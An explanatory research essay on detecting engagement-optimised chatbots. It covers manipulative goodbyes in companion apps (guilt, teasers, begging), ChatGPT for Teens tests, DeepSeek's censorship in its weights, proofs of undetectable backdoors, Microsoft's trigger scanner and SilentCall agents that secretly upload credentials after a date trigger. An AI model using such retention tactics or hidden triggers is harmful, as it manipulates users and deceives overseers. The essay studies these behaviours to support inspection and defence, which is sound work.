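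De Freitas and colleagues expected Flourish to be different because it is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. They found no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, which puts its true rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. They interpret the contrast with the other apps as evidence that a product's purpose influences its behaviour. That seems reasonable, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in its characters and probably in its instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

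Chai's result makes it harder to use goodbyes as a test. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, even though its maker had publicly described rewarding chatbots for longer conversations two years earlier. It may have changed its methods since then, but an inspector who ranked these apps by their goodbyes would have placed Chai next to the wellness app.

### Whether the replies keep people talking

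To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective reply was a teaser, in which Jessie said there was one more thing to tell them before they went. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds, a little over 80 seconds longer, and sent 3.60 messages. These differences are large, at 1.02 and 1.31 standard deviations. The other four replies kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper describes the increase in engagement as up to 14-fold, but its averages imply nearly 16-fold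 for messages and about sixfold for time.

Participants' questionnaire answers suggest that the teaser worked by making them curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer, probably because some wrote back briefly to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the increases. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were simply being polite. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

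In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a fictional company's chatbot answered a goodbye with either a neutral farewell or one of the same five manipulative replies. They rated how likely they were to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after the neutral farewell, 70 after the chatbot begged the user not to leave and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. After the teaser it was 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell. A chatbot successfully trained for both longer chats and return visits would therefore probably use many teasers and little begging. In the audit, only 15.5% of manipulative replies used a teaser or a similar appeal to fear of missing out, while 21.1% suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot. This is evidence against the idea that the apps had finely tuned their goodbyes for retention, but it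 is weak, because people who choose a possessive character may enjoy behaviour that puts off a survey participant.

The experiments are strong evidence that these replies make people stay longer. The researchers wrote the replies into Jessie's script themselves, so the experiments provide no evidence about how any app's model learned to write such replies.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

General-purpose chatbots may encourage further conversation in less obvious ways. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it said it had designed the product to support real-world relationships and healthy habits, with reminders to take breaks. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on more than 4,000 prompts sent by its testers, roughly half before the launch and nearly 2,000 afterwards. Most of the test accounts were registered to teenagers.

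The testers saw only two break reminders after the launch, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across different chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats could use ChatGPT all afternoon without seeing a reminder.

Common Sense Media also describes cues to continue as pervasive, even in conversations about a crisis. In a test about psychosis, a tester described coincidences that felt personally significant, and ChatGPT invited the tester to keep talking about them. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern but added that they didn't have to stop. It had given the same answer before the launch. Common Sense Media doesn't report how often such cues appeared, which makes it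 hard to compare ChatGPT with other chatbots.

It does give figures for questions. Among replies to prompts that warranted a crisis referral, 28% ended with a question before the launch and 2% did afterwards. An inspector who treated closing questions as a sign of engagement training would have reached very different conclusions in July and September. Such a simple count could mislead, because many of the earlier questions were safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint, and offers to continue the conversation remained after the launch. Common Sense Media criticises OpenAI for losing the safety checks.

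ChatGPT for Teens is a set of prompts, settings, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. The change could therefore have come from new instructions, without retraining. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests.

During one test conversation about severe symptoms of psychosis, the interface showed the tester two replies and a prompt to choose the better one. This is direct evidence that OpenAI was collecting preferences from an account in its teen mode. As with earlier prompts of this kind, outsiders can't tell how OpenAI used the answers.

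In a statement published in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), OpenAI said the report's testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. It said most of the testing may have finished before parental controls became active. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked to a parent's for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI says are needed, but others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. This dispute is about alerts to parents and has little bearing on the findings about break reminders or invitations to keep talking.

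On the day the report appeared, OpenAI released its own figures, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI said that fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The average of under 15 minutes is reassuring about typical use but is little guide to the heaviest users. The reminder figure needs a comparison group, since some people who had already sent 150 messages would have stopped within five minutes anyway.

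Both sides have a stake in the result. The institute that ran the tests receives money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, although Common Sense Media says the institute has complete editorial independence.

### Benchmarks of open and closed models

Benchmarks test several models on the same prompts, often without the instructions and features of a consumer app. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark based on Reddit posts about people's relationships with chatbots. It adapts some of its categories from DarkBench, an earlier benchmark of manipulative design in language models. Its 368 prompts include a user telling the chatbot that it is the only one who understands them. A judge model rates how much each reply encourages companionship, for example by flattering the user or prolonging the chat, and how much it sets boundaries, for example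 by recommending human support.

Kaffee and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, and two closed ones, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All four encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most strongly and Phi-4 least, with the closed models in between. The result does not suggest that open-weight models are more restrained than closed ones, though two models of each kind are too few for a general comparison.

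The ranking also depended on the situation, which a single overall score would hide. Claude was the most likely to reject a human role when users talked about love or friendship. When users described loneliness or mental health problems, it set boundaries about as rarely as Gemma-3, while o3-mini set them more often.

INTIMA's label for retention covers follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs to know, so a judge may apply it to ordinary politeness. Longer replies are also more likely to receive any of the labels. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that these behaviours emerge naturally when developers train general-purpose models to follow instructions. That may be right, but they tested only finished models, and comparing each one with its base model would have tested this conclusion better.

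A test from October 2026 covers newer models. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused suggestions to seek outside help. The chatbots that stopped making these suggestions soonest included all four Claude models, which are closed, and models from the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, whose developers publish weights. Here too, open and closed models behaved alike. Stopping early also doesn't clearly indicate engagement training, because a model might do it to keep the user talking, to avoid nagging or because it defers too readily.

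Other benchmarks from 2026 refine the method in different ways:

- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looks for specific hooks, including cliffhangers, unfinished topics and guilt about the user's absence. It doesn't count them if the user asked for a chatty companion. But it does count "Feel free to reach out anytime", which plenty of human customer-service staff also write.
- *CoMPASS* (2026) uses a simulated user who grows steadily more attached and persists when the chatbot suggests talking to real people. This tests whether a model gives way under pressure. The length of these conversations is no evidence of retention, since the simulated user has instructions to continue.
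- Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, vary what the user has disclosed earlier while keeping the latest message comparable. They found that the earlier disclosures could change a model's reply, and that the effect often lasted for several turns after the user returned to small talk. Single-prompt benchmarks such as INTIMA would miss this.

Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with the human supporters in a collection of emotional support conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the humans most consistently when a user stepped back from personal disclosure, rather than when the user opened up. Stepping back is not the same as leaving, but it is a natural place to look for signs that a model prolongs conversations.

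### Effects on users and aims in training

A chatbot may keep people talking even if its developer didn't train it to. The farewell experiments are good evidence that particular replies keep people talking, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. Chat records are weaker evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. But a user who was already in love with a chatbot would probably both write such messages and stay longer.

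Researchers sometimes conclude that companies designed chatbots to keep users engaged when their evidence shows only how the chatbots behave or affect users. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that language models are designed to sustain interaction, drawing partly on interviews with users. One participant said that learning about manipulative goodbyes had started to push them away from character apps. Others blamed companies' desire for engagement. Interviews are good evidence of how a product affects people, but users can't observe how a company trained it. De Freitas and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they say their audit confirms that some platforms actively exploit farewells. The audit shows that the apps' chatbots send manipulative replies, but not that anyone at the companies chose or rewarded them.

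Evidence that a chatbot is clingy may be enough for a parent deciding whether to allow an app, because a child who can't get away from it has the same problem whether the cause is a reward, a prompt or a badly chosen character. Someone checking a company's promise about training needs evidence that the chatbot was trained to increase engagement, and has to rule out other causes.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

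| Other cause | How it could prolong a chat | A test that would help to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company instructs the model to end with an offer | Run the same weights without the app's prompt |
| Character written by a user | A possessive character objects to a goodbye | Try a neutral character in the same app, then the possessive one on an unrelated model |
| App features | The app sends fixed messages or notifications, or uses another model to choose among drafts | Compare what the app displays with what the model itself writes |
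| Imitation of people in pretraining | People in novels and chat logs ask friends to stay | Give the base model the same conversation as a transcript and compare the rates |
| Raters' taste | Annotators prefer replies with a friendly offer | Show new annotators pairs of replies that differ only in the offer |
| Distillation, or training on another model's outputs | The model copies the other model's habits | Compare the two models' goodbyes, then retrain a copy without those outputs |

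The characters are an obvious possible explanation for the farewell study's results, because the study used randomly chosen popular characters on three of the apps. If PolyBuzz's users prefer jealous boyfriend characters, its rate could be high even if its model wasn't trained for engagement.

Character.AI warned people who were about to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", as quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The message is evidence about the company's design choices, but it is a feature of the app's account-deletion screen, so retraining the model would not remove it.

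Raters' preferences seem a poor explanation for the most aggressive farewell messages, since participants in the farewell study rated these messages as manipulative and said they would want to quit the app. They are a better explanation for mild offers of further help. But even if new annotators liked such offers, the inspector would not know whether the developer's annotators had rewarded them.

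Distillation makes it less clear whether a model was optimised for engagement. If a developer trained its model on replies from a chatbot that someone else had optimised for engagement, the model could inherit the behaviour, and the developer could still truthfully say that it had never used an engagement signal.

Removing the prompt is the easiest test for anyone who has the weights, but a single comparison can mislead. Suppose an app's chatbot tries to delay 40% of goodbyes. An inspector could test both its model and an unrelated one, with and without the app's prompt, and might get one of these invented sets of results:

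| | App's model, with prompt | App's model, without | Unrelated model, with prompt | Unrelated model, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is enough | 40% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| The habit is in the weights | 40% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| The prompt activates a trained habit | 40% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the inspector had tested only the app's model, the first and third cases would have looked identical. In the third, training apparently taught the model to cling to users when a prompt tells it to act as a companion. With a closed app, outsiders usually can't remove the prompt or be sure that the developer interface serves the same model. Even a habit that clearly comes from post-training could reflect more than one reward.

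### How much a sign should change an estimate

Suppose an inspector starts with a 30% probability that a chatbot was trained for engagement. The inspector then sees a sign that appears in 80% of engagement-trained models and 50% of others. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.41$$

If only 5% of other models showed the sign, the probability would rise to about 0.87. These percentages are illustrative.

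As in the 50% case, follow-up questions, offers of further help and expressions of warmth barely distinguish one explanation of a model's training from another. All the models in INTIMA encouraged companionship to some extent, and training for warmth alone can make a model more flattering. Most of the invitations to continue in ChatGPT for Teens are similarly weak evidence, though they may be inappropriate for a teenager in crisis.

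Guilt, physical restraint and withheld information when a user says goodbye are closer to the 5% case, at least for a general-purpose assistant speaking in its own voice. Such an assistant has little reason to claim that it will suffer if the user leaves. The same reply is much weaker evidence of engagement training in an app full of user-written characters. If 20% of such apps without engagement training also showed the sign, the probability would rise only to about 0.63.

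Several weak signs provide more evidence than one if they are independent. Suppose two independent signs each appear in 80% of engagement-trained models and 50% of others. Seeing both would raise the probability that a model was engagement-trained from 0.3 to about 0.52. If one cause produces both signs, the second adds little, and the probability stays near the 0.41 that one sign alone would give. In INTIMA, the judge's labels for retention and flattery overlapped more than any other pair, though the overlap was still fairly low. An inspector who treated retention and flattery as completely independent would therefore be somewhat overconfident.

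Nobody has measured how often companion apps without engagement training try to stop users from leaving. Flourish is plausibly one such app, and it produced no manipulative replies, but a reliable estimate would need many more apps. Before including an app, researchers would have to establish that its developer had used no engagement signal.

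## What running a model locally shows about its design

Developers who give their models away look like good candidates for the comparison group that research on companion apps lacks. When a model runs on a user's own computer, its developer doesn't see the conversations and earns nothing from them, so the developer may seem to have had no reason to make them longer. In full, the argument has four steps:

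1. A local model sends nothing back to its developer.
2. The developer therefore gains nothing when people use it for longer.
3. The developer therefore had no reason to train it to prolong conversations.
4. The model's design is therefore safe.

### The case for the argument

Advocates of local models make some of these claims, though mostly for other purposes. A University of California, San Francisco course page makes the first, promising "complete privacy as no data leaves your machine". Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, wrote in a 2025 post that people who use free online AI services are often the product. FlowingData's *Running an LLM on your laptop* (2025) quotes Pistilli as saying that whoever owns the technology also owns the power. *Before AI Exploits Our Chats, Let's Learn from Social Media Mistakes* (Kaffee and Pistilli, 2025)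 points to reports that Meta was preparing to target advertisements using people's conversations with its AI.

The commenter bityard, on the forum Hacker News, comes closest to the step about incentives, but applies it to search engines, which gain from keeping people searching. bityard therefore asks a local model instead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes a fully local set-up in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) and warns readers not to copy the tools and assume they are secure.

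These arguments are mainly about privacy and control. Extending them to training means inferring what a developer did months before the user downloaded the model.

The argument is most persuasive for a developer that runs no chatbot, sells no advertisements or subscriptions, and has never had access to usage logs. Such a developer would have lacked the data to train for session length, and the training would have cost it money and brought nothing in return. Someone who put the probability of engagement training at 30% for a typical consumer chatbot might reasonably put it at 5% for this developer's model.

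But that lower figure comes from the developer's business, not from where the model runs. Suppose that 80% of the open-weight models people download come from developers that also run a consumer chatbot, and that the 30% and 5% figures are right for the two groups. For someone who knows only that a model runs locally, the probability of engagement training is

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.25$$

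These invented numbers illustrate that local deployment by itself may barely change the estimate, while finding out how the developer makes money could change it a lot.

### What can leave the machine

The software that runs a model can open a network connection, even though the weights are only numbers and can't. Microsoft, in an account of its research on tampered models, warns that an attacker can hide malware in model files, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. Harmless programs also connect to the internet to search the web, download updates or report crashes. A user who wants to rely on the privacy claim should disconnect the computer or check its connections.

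An app and a set of weights can share a name but handle data differently. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, says that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. Someone running DeepSeek's weights on a disconnected computer would not be sending data there.

An app can also bring back the motive to maximise engagement, which local deployment was supposed to remove. Luong of OpenCharacter, who makes a small chatbot app, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the impetus was to "just maximise engagement" and that the top 1% of users spent three to four hours a day on the platform. The maker of such an app could build it around downloaded weights, tell the model to end its replies with a teaser, and collect usage data, all without the involvement of the weights' developer. *The case against local LLMs* argues that people who run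 a model themselves still need an app around it and have to keep the software updated and secure.

### What the developer can gain

Many developers that publish weights also sell access to the same models. Moonshot AI runs a paid service for its Kimi models, and DeepSeek has its own app. If a developer rewarded long sessions during training to benefit its app and then published the resulting weights, the downloaded model would also tend to prolong sessions, and removing that tendency would take extra work. A developer can publish a different version from the one it serves, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick, but users can't tell whether this has happened from the model's availability alone.

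Developers can also benefit from popularity without charging for downloads. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the evaluation later that year. A developer that wants many downloads has a reason to train for the approval of people who rate and compare models, rather than for the time users spend with the model. However, approval can be a proxy for engagement.

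### Signals that came before the download

Engagement signals can also enter a model without the developer wanting longer conversations. A developer may reuse ratings from its hosted chatbot or votes from a public leaderboard, or train on text that another company's model wrote. In a statement reproduced by Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek says that its pretraining data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it did not deliberately add synthetic data at that stage. If some of those answers came from a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, DeepSeek's model could have picked up some of that chatbot's habits.

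A model that people can run offline can still have been trained on engagement data. For example, someone could run Chai Research's published chatbot and reward model together on a disconnected laptop. The reward model would still pick the drafts most likely to keep the user talking, even though Chai would never learn that the conversation happened.

### DeepSeek's political answers offline

DeepSeek's R1 is a well-studied case of behaviour that persists outside the developer's service. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined how R1 answers questions that are politically sensitive in China. They describe it as the first model they know of with this kind of censorship in its downloadable weights, and not only in an online chatbot.

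The researchers first had to separate censorship from ordinary safety refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, since many asked for something harmful, so the researchers built their own set. They identified sensitive subjects from an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe and kept those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030. Because they selected questions for being censored, this count doesn't show how often R1 refuses.

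On these questions, R1 left its usual written reasoning blank. It refused outright in 2.7% of cases and gave a stock answer favourable to China in the other 97.3%, so an inspector who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of these responses. One stock answer, to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, was that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

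*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on nearly all of the 99 most frequently censored topics, R1's reasoning contained more of the sensitive keywords than its final answer did. In those cases, a user who could read the reasoning might notice what the answer had left out.

R1's censorship is in its weights, but it isn't permanent. Naseh and colleagues bypassed it in 97.86% of samples on a local copy. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent groups that reduced it by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights, largely without harming its other abilities.

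The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, has also compared R1, an updated R1 and DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, this part of the evaluation used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history and politics. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that V3.1 matched party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

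CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But its findings on political answers agree with those of the university researchers, who used a different method.

The language of the test can matter as much as the choice of model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, updated in January 2026, found that the open-weight model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Someone who tested a downloaded copy only in English would have missed most of the behaviour.

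### Separating the weights from the service

Running a model through different providers can help show whether a restriction is in its weights or in the service. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested several Chinese models on questions about company reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the questions through Moonshot's own service but answered the same 20 through another provider. If both served the same weights, the refusals must have come from a filter in Moonshot's service. Six of the refused questions were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive, so the filter also made mistakes.

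*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving ordinary political claims and claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the ordinary requests and 18% of the China-critical ones. The gap for Kimi K3 was 64 percentage points, but Moonshot's service had blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. Someone running downloaded weights would not encounter such blocks.

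The cause of most other refusals is harder to locate. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused requests about political activity in China more often than requests about the same activity in a foreign or fictional country. The gap also appeared in open-weight models, which suggests that at least some of the restriction is in the weights. But the experiments could not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the services running them.

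Researchers also disagree about whether such behaviour passes to models that other companies build from these releases. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance. In contrast, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which the company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that evidence showed they existed.

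These results are compatible because CTGT copied a model's outputs and did not start from its weights. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and its results don't explain why the censorship failed to transfer. They are a reason not to assume that a model trained on an engagement-optimised chatbot's replies will share the chatbot's habits, but they don't show that it won't.

When a copy of R1 on someone's laptop repeats a slogan about Taiwan, DeepSeek gains nothing and will never know about the user. The copy repeats the slogan because of how DeepSeek trained it, probably with its own service and Chinese law in mind. Similarly, a model trained to delay users' goodbyes on its developer's service could also do so when run on a laptop.

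### Other safety problems

Even if a developer had no reason to train for engagement, its model could be unsafe in ways unrelated to engagement. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that model (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) were also 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

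A model can harm users even when its developer has no motive to keep them engaged. The blog post *but what about video games?* (2026), which discusses local models, lists dependency and loss of skills among the problems that remain once questions about power consumption are set aside. Google's Gemma-3, whose weights anyone can download, encouraged companionship more strongly than any other model in the INTIMA benchmark.

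### What local deployment does establish

If the software makes no outside connections, the developer can't see conversations with a locally run model. This also rules out some forms of engagement optimisation from then on. The developer can't include the user in a live test of several versions, like the one OpenAI ran before choosing the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, or train the next version on the user's replies. An app might still save notes about the user and show them to the model later, which could make its responses more personal without changing the weights.

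The other main advantage is that the model stays the same. A user can calculate a short fingerprint of the weights file, called a hash, and use it later to confirm that nobody has changed the file. If an inspector finds that a hosted chatbot never tries to prolong a goodbye, that result might be out of date after the next update, whereas the same result for a local model continues to apply as long as the user keeps the same settings and instructions. Many people run compressed copies to save memory, so the inspector would need to test the copy that people use.

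All of these benefits concern how people use the model after its release. They can help an inspector find out what the model does, but they are not evidence about which training signals shaped it.

### What local deployment removes

A local user also loses protections that a provider might have supplied. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out that every copy of a model carries the restrictions in its weights, but not those a provider adds to its service. A teenager running a model at home would get none of the break reminders or parental alerts that OpenAI built into ChatGPT for Teens, however well those work, and no provider would be watching for signs of a crisis or a pattern of misuse.

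The provider of an open-weight model also can't withdraw a faulty version from people who have downloaded it. They can keep it indefinitely and may never hear about the fault. OpenAI, by contrast, could replace its flattering GPT-4o update for everyone.

Users can also remove protections that were trained into a model. Albergotti notes that if a model's censorship is easy to strip out, so are its other safeguards. A parent checking a model on a child's computer would therefore need to know whether it was the developer's original or a version someone else had modified.

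### Hidden triggers and the limits of inspection

Testing the same file repeatedly doesn't help much if the unwanted behaviour appears only after an unusual input. Such a hidden trigger, or backdoor, could be a particular phrase or something less obvious, such as the date. According to Albergotti, US officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors, but no solid evidence has established this. That lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that people could find a backdoor if there were one.

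*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that some kinds of network can contain a backdoor that inspection can't find. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it. Without the key, the bank can't find the backdoor.

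"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about backdoors that inspectors cannot detect. If the inspector can only query the program, any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) can contain a backdoor such that no efficient method would find even one input on which it differs from a clean version. If the inspector also has all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, one that uses random Fourier features and one that has a single hidden layer with random weights. Both results assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

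Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result for inspectors with full access to networks with many layers. Their backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. They prove that nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. The network has to meet three conditions:

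- Its first layer is a fixed grid of random numbers that compresses the input, and training never changes it.
- Its later layers never turn a small change into a very large one, or a large change into a very small one.
- Its inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure how closely backdoored networks resemble honest ones by a quantity $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance, which takes all the weights into account. If half of the networks an inspector examines have a backdoor, then the inspector's chance of classifying one correctly is at most

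$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon}{2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, for example, even the best test would be right only 55% of the time. The distance shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. This limit holds even for an inspector with unlimited computing power, who could find the suspicious pairs by exhaustive search. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one would not show that anybody had planted it.

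This proof doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, because developers train a chatbot's first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 result that covers some language models, but say that its methods are far from practical and that even the models it describes without backdoors are contrived. The proofs show that having all of a model's weights doesn't guarantee that an inspector can find a backdoor, but they don't show that any downloadable chatbot has an undetectable one.

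There may also be a practical reason for optimism. Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if a model can learn a trigger from training examples, an inspector with the weights can reconstruct it.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without prior information about the triggers or their effects. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) first prompt the model with an empty chat template, as Barbero and colleagues did to extract training data, and collect 510 outputs under different settings. Models with a backdoor often reproduce the training examples used to create it, including the trigger.

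The scanner then looks for recurring fragments of text and tests each one in front of ordinary prompts. When a fragment is a real trigger, the model tends to process it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, produce more predictable text, and reply differently than it normally would. The scanner combines measures of these effects into a score, keeps the ten best candidates, and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's replies. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour.

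In the main test, a fixed phrase made each poisoned model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of the 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on the 13 clean ones.

| Model | Poisoned copies | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
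| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models already available online | 2 | 2 |

The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how the scanner would perform on the much larger models behind leading chatbots. The 41 models were also variations on one task, and many differed only in the fine-tuning method or the random starting point, so the 88% success rate is good evidence about that type of backdoor but much weaker evidence about others. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

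In a harder test, the trigger made models write insecure code, which could take many forms. The scanner found working triggers in five of six models. Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and may miss some other types of trigger. It says the scanner should be only one of several defences.

A trigger that made a chatbot clingy would be more like the insecure-code trigger, because a model can discourage someone from leaving in many ways. The final check would also need a measure of clinginess, since Bullwinkel and colleagues measured only repeated text and security flaws in code.

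Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a trigger of the fixed kind, and the scanner finds nothing. At the 88% success rate, that chance falls to about 1.3%. If the scanner can't detect the kind of trigger the inspector is worried about, the chance stays at 10%.

### Detection work since the scanner

The scanner depends on the model reproducing the text of its trigger, which is less likely when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues examined this with a model trained to react to people obsessed with a fictional franchise, with Harry Potter as the main example. Of the 512 texts they sampled from the model, only one was related to the trigger. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book but lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the behaviour. They tested the idea behind the scanner without running all of its steps,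 but the result suggests that sampling alone would rarely expose such a trigger.

Their own method of comparing the model with a reference ranked that text second of the 512. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have had to recognise the useful clue.

Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method compares its weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusually the weights respond to it. In two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. However, an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it. In Khilar's tests, two kinds of deliberate evasion reduced its success to 0 of 16 and 0 of 2. The results don't cover models much larger than a billion parameters, and the method needs the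 original model, which many open-weight releases don't include.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined what happens inside a model once the trigger is known. It used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. An inspector who found a feature that responded to a suspicious phrase would therefore need further tests to find out what the feature did.

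For models that can act on a user's computer, watching their actions may be more practical than searching for triggers. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied local agents that worked normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents uploaded the user's passwords or other credentials alongside their ordinary work and never mentioned it in their replies. Standard benchmarks did not distinguish these agents from clean ones. The weights file had not changed, so a user who had tested it thoroughly the year before would have had no warning.

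Pallakonda and colleagues tested three methods that did detect the problem, each requiring different access. A model hub with the original model and the training recipe could train a clean version and compare the weights. Anyone with only the published weights could sample unusually random outputs and look for the malicious command. Someone without access to the weights could use a monitor that checks each command before the computer runs it. The monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise others.

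## Company records, legal powers and proofs of training

A developer's records can show facts about training that can't be found in the model. Suppose an inspector suspects that a chatbot answers goodbyes with a new question because its developer rewarded longer chats. The reward code would show whether the reward used anything from the usage logs. The launch criteria, the results a version must achieve before release, might include a target for how many users return after a week. The experiment logs would show how the rejected versions did on the same measure.

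The inspector also has to connect these records to the released model. A reward script in a company folder proves only that somebody wrote it. A training log that lists the script, the settings and a hash of the resulting weights is much better evidence, because anyone with the weights can recompute the hash. Employees' messages can explain a choice, such as why Meta's team rewarded heart reactions.

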